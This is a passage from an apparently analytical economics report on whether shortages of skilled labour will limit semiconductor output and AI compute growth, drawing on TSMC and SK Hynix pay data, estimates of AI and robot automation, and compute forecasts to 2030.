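Y = 1 ÷ (0.25 ÷ L + 0.75 ÷ K)

where L and K both start at 1. If capital rises to 10, output is 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.075), or 3.1. Even unlimited capital could raise output only to 4. The next table shows what ten times the capital does with the same number of workers, for several elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Pay per worker | Labour's share |
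|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 times | 2.6 times | 10% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 5.6 times | 5.6 times | 25% |
| 0.5 | 3.1 times | 9.5 times | 77% |
| Near 0 | no increase | – | close to 100% |

If the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of workers should push up labour's share as capital accumulates. The effect is visible after capital has doubled just once. Output rises by 68 per cent in the Cobb-Douglas case and by 60 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5, a difference that would be hard to detect in practice. But labour's share stays at 25 per cent in the first case and rises to 40 per cent in the second. A steep rise in the share would therefore be good evidence that workers were scarce and machines couldn't replace them.

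Fabs can replace some engineering work with software. McKinsey describes a chip company whose computer system held back 15 per cent of batches at final test. Reviewing them took about half of the test engineers' time. About 70 per cent of the decisions were simple enough for software, and the engineers moved on to harder cases and to raising yield. McKinsey sells advice on such projects, so it has a reason to choose successful examples. The harder cases still needed engineers, which suggests that substitution gets more difficult once the simple decisions are automated.

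### TSMC's pay since 2018

TSMC's figures allow a rough test. The headcounts up to 2024 come from TickerLeague, which collects them from annual reports. Taipei Times (2020) gives total pay for 2018, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC reports big rise in employee compensation in recent years* (2025) gives it for 2020. The last two columns are in millions of New Taiwan dollars.

| Year | Employees | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Pay and benefits (NT$ billion) | Pay as share of revenue | Revenue per employee | Pay per employee |
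|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 48,752 | 1,031 | 108 | 10.5% | 21 | 2.2 |
| 2020 | 56,831 | 1,339 | 141 | 10.5% | 24 | 2.5 |
| 2024 | 83,825 | 2,894 | 302 | 10.4% | 35 | 3.6 |
| 2025 | over 90,000 | 3,809 | 396 | 10.4% | about 42 | about 4.4 |

Revenue per employee doubled in seven years, and pay per employee doubled with it. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, labour's share should rise in proportion to output per worker, so pay should have gone from about 10 to about 21 per cent of revenue, but that share hardly changed.

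This fits the Cobb-Douglas model, but there are other possible explanations. Part of the revenue growth came from higher prices rather than more output. Better technology may also have raised output per worker by letting each engineer look after more production, without making workers scarcer. And TSMC's way of setting pay could have kept labour's share steady by itself.

Bonuses now make up more than half of TSMC's payroll. Bruyas (2026) reports that the company paid a record NT$206 billion in bonuses and profit sharing for 2025, an average of more than NT$2.64 million (about $84,000) per worker. TSMC sets the profit-sharing half of that sum as a percentage of profit, and this half came to about 4.8 per cent of profit before tax and bonuses in both 2024 and 2025. Pay therefore rises with chip prices, as it does at SK Hynix, whether or not the company is short of staff.

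Ordinary pay is therefore more informative. If profit sharing was also half of all bonuses in 2024, the rest of the payroll grew by 18 per cent in 2025, or at most 10 per cent per employee. Some of that growth may have come from overtime and from hiring in Arizona, where wages are higher. For 2026, TSMC announced average raises of 3 to 5 per cent, with up to 9 per cent for its best performers. These are decent raises, but a company losing output for lack of staff would probably offer more.

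TSMC also increased its workforce by about 9 per cent a year between 2018 and 2025. That is slower than its revenue growth of about 21 per cent, but the model assumes that the workforce doesn't grow at all. Suppose that TSMC keeps adding staff at this rate while its capital grows by 30 per cent a year. After five years, its output would be 3.0 times as high in the Cobb-Douglas case and 2.7 times as high with an elasticity of 0.5, compared with 3.7 times if staff grew as fast as capital. Slow hiring could thus reduce TSMC's output by a fifth to a quarter by then, but it wouldn't stop growth.

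### Pay below what a worker adds

Low pay growth can coexist with a shortage if the employer has bargaining power. For example, if an experienced engineer added NT$8 million a year to TSMC's output but had no other local offer above NT$4 million, TSMC could keep that engineer for a little more than NT$4 million. It would hire more people at that wage, but it might not want to raise the wage to attract them, because it would then have to pay its existing engineers more too. The company would then have unfilled posts even though its accounts showed low labour costs.

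When employers have bargaining power, the level of engineers' pay does not reveal a shortage, but the trend might. If engineers always receive half of the value they add, their share of the cost still rises when they become scarcer. The share would stay flat only if the employer's bargaining power grew or a formula set the pay. TSMC uses such a formula for a large part of its payroll.

TSMC's engineers may be worth more to the company than they are paid. Bruyas reports that Chinese chipmakers were offering Taiwanese engineers several times their current salaries. However, these offers may overstate what one more engineer would add at TSMC, because a Chinese company could be paying for knowledge that it lacks and that thousands of TSMC employees already have.

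Average pay may also hide differences between groups. TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year* gives that figure as the average for employees worldwide, but only "over US$60,000" for engineering roles in Taiwan, which may be the pay of recent recruits. Neither figure shows what TSMC pays engineers who have led several production ramps, who are the most likely to be scarce. New Kerala (2026) relays a report that C.C. Wei said salaries would grow faster for entry-level employees than for senior ones. If experience were the scarcest thing at TSMC, we might expect the opposite. But Wei also spoke of helping society, so he may have wanted to treat junior staff more fairly.

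### Why memory workers earn so much more

SK Hynix expects to pay bonuses of about $500,000 per employee for 2026, six times TSMC's average for 2025. Yet the two companies share out about the same fraction of their operating profit, a tenth at SK Hynix and almost 11 per cent at TSMC. The difference comes from profit per employee, which is about seven times as high at SK Hynix because memory has become so expensive.

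Labour's share is a poor guide to scarcity when bonuses are a fixed fraction of profit. As SK Hynix's profit grows, ordinary wages and depreciation become small in comparison, and labour's share of the total approaches a tenth. The share can therefore fall even as the press reports half-million-dollar bonuses, however scarce HBM engineers are.

### The labour inside purchased machines

All these figures leave out most of the human work that goes into a chip. In 2025 TSMC spent NT$1,272 billion on plant and equipment, 3.2 times its payroll, and roughly another NT$790 billion on materials, power and outside services. Part of that money paid the suppliers' staff, and part went to the suppliers' own suppliers, who also have staff.

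We can estimate the total if we assume that each supplier spends 20 per cent of its revenue on pay and 50 per cent on purchases from similar companies. The pay contained in one dollar of purchases is then

0.20 + 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50² × 0.20 + … = 0.20 ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

On these assumptions, TSMC's purchases contained about NT$820 billion of other companies' pay, twice its own payroll. Including this pay raises labour's share of TSMC's total spending on staff, plant and purchases from 16 to about 50 per cent. The two assumed percentages are illustrative, but most realistic values would give a total far above TSMC's own payroll.

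The price of capital stays constant only if toolmakers can expand too. Suppose that toolmakers and the companies that make parts for their tools have the same production function as the fab, and that their workforces can't grow either.

| Workforces that can't grow | Total labour share | Output with ten times the remaining capital | Rise in output for a 1% higher chip price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab | 25% | 5.6 times | 3.0% |
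| Fab and toolmakers | 44% | 3.7 times | 1.3% |
| Fab, toolmakers and parts makers | 58% | 2.6 times | 0.7% |

Output responds much less to higher prices when the shortage of people extends down the supply chain. This is the best version of Erdil's claim, which covered the whole supply chain and not only fabs. But the problem is smaller than the table suggests, because these workforces can grow. ASML raised its output of EUV scanners by almost half in 2026. Many of the workers who contribute to a fab, such as steelworkers and truck drivers, have skills common in other industries, and chipmakers can attract them with modest pay rises.

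The more serious possibility is a small group of specialists whom nobody can replace quickly, such as the people who make and measure Zeiss's mirrors for EUV scanners. Suppose such a group accounts for 1 per cent of the cost of chips, its size is fixed, and its elasticity of substitution with all other inputs is 0.2. If the other inputs double, output rises 1.9-fold, so the specialists hardly seem to matter. But if the other inputs rise fourfold, output rises only 2.9-fold, and however much they grow, output cannot exceed about 3.2 times its original level.

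The specialists' share of the cost would be a poor warning of the limit. It would be 1 per cent at the start and, if their pay reflected what they add, about 14 per cent after the first doubling. By then the industry would be close to the limit, and training a precision optician takes three and a half years. Any rise in the specialists' pay would appear in TSMC's accounts only as a higher price for scanners.

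## How much faster could chips be made if AI or robots did the work?

If AI did all the desk work in the chip industry, output would probably rise only modestly in the first two or three years, because chipmakers are already building the fabs that will open in that time. Robots that also did the manual work could raise output much more, since they could build new fabs and machines as well as run existing ones. How much more depends mainly on whether specialised toolmakers such as ASML and Zeiss could multiply their output once they no longer had to train people.

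### Which delays would disappear

Desk work means everything people do at a computer, from designing circuits to planning a building site. Manual work includes repairing machines, welding pipes and assembling scanners.

| Stage | If AI does the desk work | If robots also do the manual work | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Coding, checking and layout take months instead of years | Little changes | Simulations, masks, the first wafers, any respin |
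| Ramp | Engineers' analysis takes days, and good guesses save trials | Little changes | Months for each wafer to cross the fab; reliability tests |
| Maintenance | Diagnosis is faster | Repairs start at once, day or night | Pumping out chambers, processing test wafers |
| Construction | Plans and permit applications are ready sooner | Large crews work around the clock | Officials' decisions, curing concrete, testing |
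| Toolmaking | Planning and test software improve | Nobody has to train for years | Polishing and measuring mirrors, assembly, calibration |

Design would speed up the most. Suppose a chip takes 30 months from concept to first samples, including four months for masks and wafers. If AI did the other 26 months' work ten times as fast, the samples would arrive in less than seven months. Fabs would get better designs sooner but wouldn't make more chips.

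Faster maintenance would help much less. The etcher in the earlier example needed ten hours for each repair and was available 95 per cent of the time. If four of those hours go on pumping out the chamber and processing test wafers, even instant diagnosis and repair would raise availability only to 98 per cent. Higher yield could add more, but the gain is limited by how many dies already work. Perfect yield would double the output of a fab where half the dies work, but would add only 18 per cent where 85 per cent do.

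Robots could make up for shortages of construction specialists and work at night when sites would otherwise be idle. A large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work to build. About 4,000 robots working day and night at human speed could supply 35 million hours in a year, if the site had room for them and the work didn't have to follow a strict order. But some of the work does have to follow a strict order. Concrete often takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months to reveal faults that develop slowly.

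Toolmaking might change even more. A precision optician trains for three and a half years, but once one robot could do the job, its maker could copy the software to every other robot. Getting the first robot to that point might be hard, because few people do this work and much of what they know is tacit.

### Why work at ten times the speed doesn't give ten times the output

If a share f of a project's duration becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole project speeds up by

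1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

If desk work takes a quarter of the total time and AI does it ten times as fast, the whole process becomes about 1.3 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.75 + 0.025)). Even if desk work were instantaneous, the process would be only 1.33 times as fast.

| Share of duration that gets faster | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
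| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 4 times |

The economists Jones and Tonetti found a similar limit in American history. They calculated that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but the machines they already used had kept improving, 87 per cent of the productivity growth in the private business sector between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost. This suggests that robots able to take over manual tasks would speed up chipmaking more than making desk work even faster would.

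The formula can overstate the gain when steps overlap, because finishing a plan early saves no time if the builders are still waiting for concrete to cure. It can also understate the gain, because better thinking can reduce the amount of physical work, which is fixed in the formula. Suppose engineers need four rounds of trials to fix a yield problem, each with three months of wafer processing and one month of analysis. The work takes 16 months, or 12.4 months if the analysis is ten times as fast, which is the same 1.3-fold gain. But if AI also chose its trials well enough to need only two rounds, the work would take 6.2 months, a 2.6-fold gain. So the benefit during a ramp depends at least as much on how well AI can guess the cause of a defect as on how fast it works.

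### A fab engineer's estimate

In a post on LessWrong, an engineer who builds AI models for one of Samsung's American fabs estimated how much faster chipmaking capacity would grow if AI could do all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed. The estimate starts from a forecast by the trade association SEMI that capacity at 7 nm and below will grow by 14 per cent a year. With such AI, the engineer expects growth of 16.8 to 18.2 per cent a year over the next two to three years. If that continued for five years, capacity would end up 13 to 20 per cent higher than without it.

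Physical steps would arguably still limit how fast chips could be made. ASML's suppliers would need time to expand, and fabs would still have to process real wafers to improve yield. Simulation couldn't replace those wafers, partly because some faults appear only at full production volume.

The engineer is 70 to 80 per cent confident in this analysis of the bottlenecks but calls the growth figure a guess, though it is close to what the formula gives. If the whole expansion process ran 1.3 times as fast, growth of 14 per cent a year would become about 18 per cent. The top of the range is therefore consistent with desk work accounting for about a quarter of the expansion time.

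The post's details may be unreliable. The engineer says they used an AI model heavily in the research and writing, but reviewed every line. The post gives ASML's output of EUV scanners as about 65 per quarter in some places and 65 per year in others. The yearly figure is more realistic, since 65 a quarter would be 260 a year, more than twice what ASML hopes to make in 2028. The error doesn't change the post's estimate, but only because the estimate isn't calculated from ASML's output.

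The starting point of 18 per cent growth a year also looks low for AI chips. One analyst estimates that TSMC's capacity at 3 nm and 5 nm is growing by about 25 per cent a year. If spending alone can push growth above 18 per cent at the most important manufacturer, the physical limits must be looser than the post suggests.

The estimate for robots is the least convincing part. The engineer expects the same range even if capable humanoid robots arrive too, because fabs already use specialised machines for nearly everything except repairs. Robots that did repairs perfectly might raise production by less than 1 per cent, and fitting one wrong seal could cause enormous losses. This is a good argument about robots inside a working fab, but the post also lists construction work and tool assembly among the main limits on growth and hardly considers what robots could do there.

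### The case for a tenfold rise

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation describes as a rough note, makes a much more optimistic case. It covers physical production in general and predicts large gains even before robots replace manual workers.

In the first stage, AI plans and directs the work while people carry it out. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch what they do and advise them. Forethought combines three gains:

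| Source of the gain | Reasoning | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| Better-directed workers | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | about 2 times |
| Better-run firms | The top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average | about 3 times |
| More manual workers | People whose desk jobs disappear take up manual work | about 2 times |

These multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. A forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* says this could happen within a few years.

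Robots then take over the manual work and start building more robots. Forethought estimates in two ways how long the number of robots would initially take to double. The first is based on American manufacturers, which produce roughly $1 of value a year for every $2 of physical capital they use. At that rate, factories that built only more factories could double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The second is based on a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots stretches this to one or two years, and free AI labour brings it back to about one year.

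Forethought isn't fully consistent here, because it suggests "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Both figures are much shorter than the six years the world's stock of robots most recently took to double. Later doublings would be faster, because robots would get cheaper as factories made more of them. Forethought suggests doublings could eventually take days or weeks, based on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply.

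Little of the tenfold gain would carry over to a leading-edge fab. TSMC is already one of the best-run manufacturers in its industry, so it would benefit little from changes that bring average firms up to the level of the top ones. Better technicians can't get ten times as many wafers out of scanners that already run day and night. Extra manual workers would be more useful on building sites and at toolmakers, but former office workers would still have to learn skills such as welding gas pipes. Multiplying the gains together may also count some of them twice, since good firms are productive partly because they employ good workers.

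### Would chips hold back an automated economy?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, studies the robot stage in more detail in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Binder replaces every worker with robots and computing power, assumes the economy reinvests all its output, and calculates how fast it could grow with 2017 production methods. In his model, with average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, output doubles every 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week the machines run.

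Today's economy couldn't grow that fast immediately, because it makes too few machines and too many consumer goods. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that energy production, Binder's preferred measure of the economy's size, would take about four years to double after full automation. The next doubling would take about half as long.

One reader of the first part expected leading-edge chips to be the main bottleneck, because even huge spending might not expand such a complex industry quickly. Binder, who posts as djbinder, doubted this because chips would be a small part of the physical capital that an automated economy needs, and because the industry could make up for long lead times by producing more at once. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) added that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly.

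The first reason is weak, because a shortage of even a cheap input can stop production. Binder's calculation shows that an automated economy could afford expensive chips, but it doesn't show that those chips would be available to buy.

His tables are also too coarse to settle the question, because the model of the transition has only 71 sectors and can't separate an EUV scanner from more ordinary machinery. The data cover American industry in 2017, before any chipmaker used EUV scanners in volume production. Binder acknowledged that he hadn't investigated chips in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector.

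Binder's conclusion depends heavily on how much computing an AI worker needs. His central assumption is that a server with eight GPUs can replace about 130 people, so replacing 100 million people would take around 6 million GPUs. This figure relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. If AI workers needed 1,000 times as much computing, replacing the same number of people would take 6 billion GPUs. Binder accepts that costs on that scale could slow growth a lot, but expects them to fall quickly.

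He also argues that a few tasks that only people can do wouldn't stop growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. That works for jobs people can learn quickly, but less well for making EUV mirrors, which takes years to learn.

A forum member who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

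### Can toolmakers expand despite long delays?

The engineer and Binder agree that factories and machines take time to build, but disagree about whether specialised toolmakers can still increase their output quickly. The engineer thinks even very capable AI could hardly raise ASML's capacity. Binder assumes that robots can build more production lines and run them side by side.

A simplified version of Binder's correction for construction delays shows how much depends on this. Without delays, his automated economy grows at a continuous rate of about 0.8 a year. If all new capital starts producing only after a delay of d years, the growth rate g solves

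g = 0.8 × e^(−g × d)

| Delay before new capital produces | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 123% | 10 months |
| 1 year | 63% | 17 months |
| 2 years | 46% | 22 months |
| 4 years | 31% | 31 months |

Long delays slow growth a great deal, but even a four-year delay would allow much faster growth than the engineer expects. To get a figure as low as 17 or 18 per cent, we also have to assume that something can't be copied, such as the skill of the people who make the mirrors. The calculation uses a rate for the whole economy, and a fab's own rate may be quite different.

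ASML's recent record gives some support to Binder. The company is studying how to make two and a half times as many standard EUV scanners in 2028 as in 2025, without AI that can do everyone's desk work. Much of the time it plans to save on each scanner comes from testing less, so part of what looks like an unavoidable physical delay was a choice about how to organise the work. The engineer would change their mind if AI helped ASML go from 65 scanners a year to more than 200 within two years, compared with the 110 that ASML's own plans would reach in that time.

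Zeiss's expansion in Oberkochen better supports the engineer's view, since the first new building took four years. Robots might shorten such projects, but AI that only did desk work would leave most of the building and polishing to people.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The engineer's forecast covers two to three years, and in Binder's model energy production can't double in the first two years even with full automation. If AI did only desk work, the engineer's range is plausible over two or three years as a gain on top of the growth chipmakers would have achieved anyway. Over ten years, with robots that could build scanners and fabs, it would probably be far too low.

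### What AI has done in fabs so far

Results from fabs don't yet show how much faster chips could be made if AI or robots did the work. Chipmakers rarely publish their yields, how often their machines are available or how many people they need per wafer, and there seem to be no public figures for 2025 or 2026 that isolate AI's effect on any of these.

Instead, they mostly publish descriptions. *AI Is Both the Problem and the Solution Driving Semiconductor Manufacturing Forward* (2026) reports a conference talk by Hui Peng Koh, a vice president at GlobalFoundries, which makes older types of chip. The company uses AI to monitor measurements continuously, which sometimes reveals a problem hours or days before it would show up in finished products. GlobalFoundries adds simulated measurements for products it makes only a few times a year, so that the AI has enough data to learn from. Koh said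 that engineers now manage "the system" instead of charts, but the report doesn't show how much yield improved or whether the fab needed fewer engineers.

Samsung's plans are more ambitious. Press reports in early 2024 said that it wanted to run fabs without human workers by 2030. According to Wondrasek's *The AI Megafactory Revolution Transforming Semiconductor Manufacturing Infrastructure*, a guide on a software company's website, Samsung is using 50,000 GPUs to run digital copies of its production lines and to speed up by 20 times the calculations that adjust a mask so that its patterns print correctly. If those calculations took two weeks of a 30-month project, doing them 20 times as fast would shorten the project by less than 2 per cent.

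Samsung is still some way from running a fab without people, if the union's figures for the night of the April 2026 protest are roughly right. TSMC, which also automates heavily, still hires thousands of people a year. ASE's newer packaging plants need fewer people per dollar invested, but we can't infer from that whether plants open sooner or make more chips from the same machines.

The length of ramps would be a better test, because desk work affects a fab's output most during the ramp. TSMC's ramps take one to two years. If several new fabs reached full output in half that time on a new process, that would be good evidence that AI was saving rounds of trials as well as hours of analysis. HBM production may be harder to speed up in this way. Unoh Kwon of SK Hynix told the same conference that ordinary inspection can miss defects in stacks of up to 20 dies because of where they lie. AI can't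 learn from a fault that no sensor has recorded, so toolmakers may have to build better sensors first.

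## What do these limits imply for forecasts of AI compute?

Until about 2028, AI compute growth depends mainly on factories and machines that chipmakers have already built or ordered. After that, labour matters much more, though the best-known forecasts leave it out. If chipmakers' capital grew by 50 per cent a year and their skilled staff by only 5 per cent, output in the first year would be only slightly lower than if staff had kept pace, but the AI compute stock at the end of 2030 could be a quarter to two thirds smaller.

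### How to build a compute forecast

A forecast adds each year's new chips to the older ones still in use:

stock at end of year = surviving stock + chips sold × computing power per chip

Forecasters often measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do, so a Google TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. These ratios come from the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ.

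Both the number of chips shipped and the computing power of each chip can change quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e because the newer chips were also more powerful.

Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that owners retire. It puts a chip's typical life at three to six years, so this makes little difference while sales grow fast. If sales grow g-fold every year and each chip lasts T years, the retired share of all chips ever sold is

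g^(−T)

If AI chips last four years, owners would have retired less than 3 per cent of all the compute ever installed if that total grew 2.5-fold a year, but almost half if it grew only 20 per cent a year. A forecast of a slowdown therefore has to include retirements.

Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

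### How fast the stock is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the AI compute stock tripled in 2025 and that companies added 2.7 times as much compute that year as in 2024. In October 2026 it reported that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means doubling every nine months. That quarterly figure had grown about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

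Some signs point to a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

Other published growth rates measure different things. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that total computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. An older estimate of 2.3-fold a year since 2019 covers only Nvidia's chips. All these estimates are rough. The 90 per cent ranges for individual chips typically run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central figure.

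### What the main forecasts assume

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) estimated that a single training run could reach about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of the decade, roughly 10,000 times what GPT-4 needed. The estimate took account of power, chip production, data and the delays inside very large computer clusters. It assumed that chip output would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year, in line with packaging and HBM, and had no separate input for labour.

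So far, chip production has kept up with that forecast. TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity in 2025, close to the top of the assumed range. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 25 times GPT-4's total. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would require the largest runs to grow about threefold a year, less than the roughly fivefold annual growth since 2020.

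The 2024 study predicted that power would be the tightest constraint. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production overtook it in 2026.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of experts, also projects that training compute will reach 10,000 times GPT-4's by 2030 if current trends continue. It considers 100,000 times possible. Reaching that from Grok 4 would take growth of about 4.5-fold a year. Labour isn't a separate input in this projection either.

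The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is more explicit about chip supply, but it also leaves out the people who make the chips. It expected the number of chips made to grow 1.65-fold a year and their efficiency 1.35-fold, for combined growth of about 2.2-fold. On that basis, the world's stock would rise from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The forecast implied a stock of about 18 million by the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million sold.

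Epoch AI based its May 2026 projection of AI compute on spending. Spending on AI was growing by about 70 per cent a year, and chips were becoming about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Multiplying the two growth factors (1.7 × 1.3) gives 2.2-fold annual growth in compute, and Epoch AI's own range is two- to threefold. This method also leaves out labour, and it works only if suppliers can turn extra money into extra chips.

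CNAS expects chip production to be the limit on AI compute growth for at least another year, because TSMC and the memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022 for fear of building too much. In explaining the shortage, CNAS doesn't mention a lack of workers.

Forecasts to 2050 are even more speculative. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) estimates how many AI systems with traits such as goals and personality might exist by then, partly by extending trends in chip production and efficiency. Shiller expects demand to be more of a limit than supply, because the industry has met demand for processors over the past half-century. That record suggests supply can keep up in the long run, but the industry has rarely had to more than double its yearly output of computing power for several years in a row.

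Leaving labour out of forecasts has been reasonable so far. Past growth in chip output already reflects whatever difficulty companies had in hiring, so extending the trend accounts for that difficulty without measuring it. The method fails if hiring gets harder, or if growth moves to parts of the supply chain where training workers takes longer.

### A projection from packaging

For a simple projection of new compute in 2026, we can multiply the growth in packaging capacity by the growth in computing power per packaged wafer. The assumptions are:

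- Packaging capacity grows by 54 per cent, from 65,000 to 100,000 CoWoS wafers a month.
- Each wafer carries 40 per cent more computing power than a year earlier.
- Supplies of memory and leading-edge wafers keep up.
- Owners retire no chips.

New compute then grows by a factor of 1.54 × 1.40, or about 2.2.

The first figure combines the low end of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025 (65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month) with the middle of its range for the end of 2026 (90,000 to 110,000). Using the middle of both ranges gives 43 per cent growth in capacity and 2.0-fold growth in compute. But a year's output depends on average capacity during the year. If capacity rises steadily between the year-end figures, the 2026 average is 58 per cent above the 2025 average, which again gives 2.2-fold growth in compute. The China Times' higher estimate of 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 would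 give 2.6-fold growth.

The second figure may be slightly too high. Average packaging capacity roughly doubled in 2025 while new compute grew 2.7-fold, so computing power per wafer rose by only about 30 per cent. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that performance per chip has grown about 60 per cent a year since 2015, but part of that came from putting more silicon in each package, and part from simpler number formats, where little room for improvement remains.

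The table below shows the total stock of AI compute, in millions of H100e, if new compute keeps growing at the same rate after 2026. The first two rows follow from Epoch AI's estimates.

| Year | New compute | Total sold by year-end | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 7 | – |
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0 times |
| 2026 | 29 | 49 | 2.4 times |
| 2027 | 62 | 111 | 2.3 times |
| 2028 | 134 | 244 | 2.2 times |

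Growth in the total falls towards 2.2-fold because the surge of earlier years matters less over time. By this calculation, growth could slow from threefold to 2.4-fold without any new bottleneck.

A shortage of memory or wafers could make the third assumption wrong. TrendForce expects HBM shipments to grow by 50 to 60 per cent in 2027, so each gigabyte would have to support about 40 per cent more computing. Wafers look sufficient overall. If the designers' use of leading-edge wafers grew by 54 per cent a year and total supply by 25 per cent, they would use about 22 per cent of the supply in 2028, up from 12 per cent in 2025, though the supply of 3 nm wafers would be tighter.

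### Adding labour to the projection

The packaging calculation treats people as if they came with the machines. To separate them, we can use the production functions from the discussion of labour's share, with a starting share of 25 per cent. Suppose that capital grows by 50 per cent in a year and skilled staff by 5 per cent. In the Cobb-Douglas case, output grows by a factor of

1.50^0.75 × 1.05^0.25 = 1.37

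So output rises by 37 per cent, instead of the 50 per cent it would reach if staff grew as fast as capital. With computing power per chip still rising by 40 per cent, new compute grows 1.9-fold instead of 2.1-fold.

The next table extends these growth rates from the 2025 figures to 2030 for several elasticities of substitution. The last column is in millions of H100e.

| Elasticity of substitution | Chip output after one year | Chip output after five years | Total sold by end of 2030 |
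|---|---|---|---|
| Staff also grows 50% a year | +50% | 7.6 times | 1,030 |
| 2 | +38% | 5.5 times | 790 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | +37% | 4.9 times | 720 |
| 0.5 | +35% | 3.4 times | 560 |
| 0.2 | +30% | 1.8 times | 360 |

The results for elasticities of 0.5 and 2 differ by only three percentage points in the first year, but after five years the higher output is more than 60 per cent above the lower. A year or two of good results would therefore be weak evidence about whether labour will limit output in 2030.

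Staff growth of 5 per cent a year is a cautious assumption, since TSMC has increased its workforce by about 9 per cent a year. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth of 9 per cent would bring output after five years to 3.8 times its starting level, instead of 3.4 times. Higher productivity has the same effect as more hiring. If staff grew by 5 per cent a year and automation also let each person look after 10 per cent more production every year, output after five years would be 4.5 times its starting level.

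Money could limit growth in AI compute before labour does. Epoch AI expects yearly spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Growth of 50 per cent a year would take it to about $5 trillion in 2030. If investors spent much less than that, chipmakers would also need fewer workers.

Forecasters discuss training runs that use 10,000 or 100,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If each run lasts 100 days and uses 30 per cent of that capacity, the smaller one takes about 39 million H100e and the larger one 390 million. The smaller run would need 4 to 11 per cent of all the chips sold by the end of 2030, so it looks possible in every row of the table. The larger one would need 38 per cent in the top row, more than half in the Cobb-Douglas case, and more than all of them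 with an elasticity of 0.2.

### What sets output in one, four and ten years

Within a year, chipmakers are limited to their installed lines, though they can run those lines harder. According to CNAS, TSMC's 3 nm lines went from about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 to around 100 per cent or more by the end of that year, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance. An increase from 70 to 100 per cent raises output by 43 per cent without new machines, but it can happen only once. Forecasters who extrapolate from such a period will overestimate later growth.

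Designers can also use existing production lines for better chips. In March 2026, when sales to China stalled, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from its older H200 to its new Rubin generation. Workers affect output over this period mainly by raising yield or going on strike, since new recruits take too long to train to make much difference.

Over two to four years, output depends on the fabs and machines now on order. The investment cuts of 2023 and 2024 help explain why chips were scarce in 2026, and the much higher spending of 2026 should raise output from about 2028. The Star's *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that TSMC planned to build nine phases of fabs and packaging plants in 2026. TSMC also expected its capacity for 2 nm and its successor, A16, to grow by 70 per cent a year from 2026 to 2028. That capacity starts from a small base, so leading-edge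 capacity as a whole will grow more slowly.

A shortage of builders or installers in this period would mostly delay growth, which would continue once the new plants opened. If packaging capacity is growing by 54 per cent a year and every new plant opens six months late, output at any given date is 19 per cent lower than planned.

Chipmakers haven't yet ordered most of the machines they will need more than about four years from now, and many of the people who will build and run those machines haven't been trained. Forecasts that far ahead therefore depend on how quickly toolmakers can expand and how well machines or software can replace scarce specialists. A forecaster who extends 2.2-fold growth to 2035 assumes that neither will be a serious problem.

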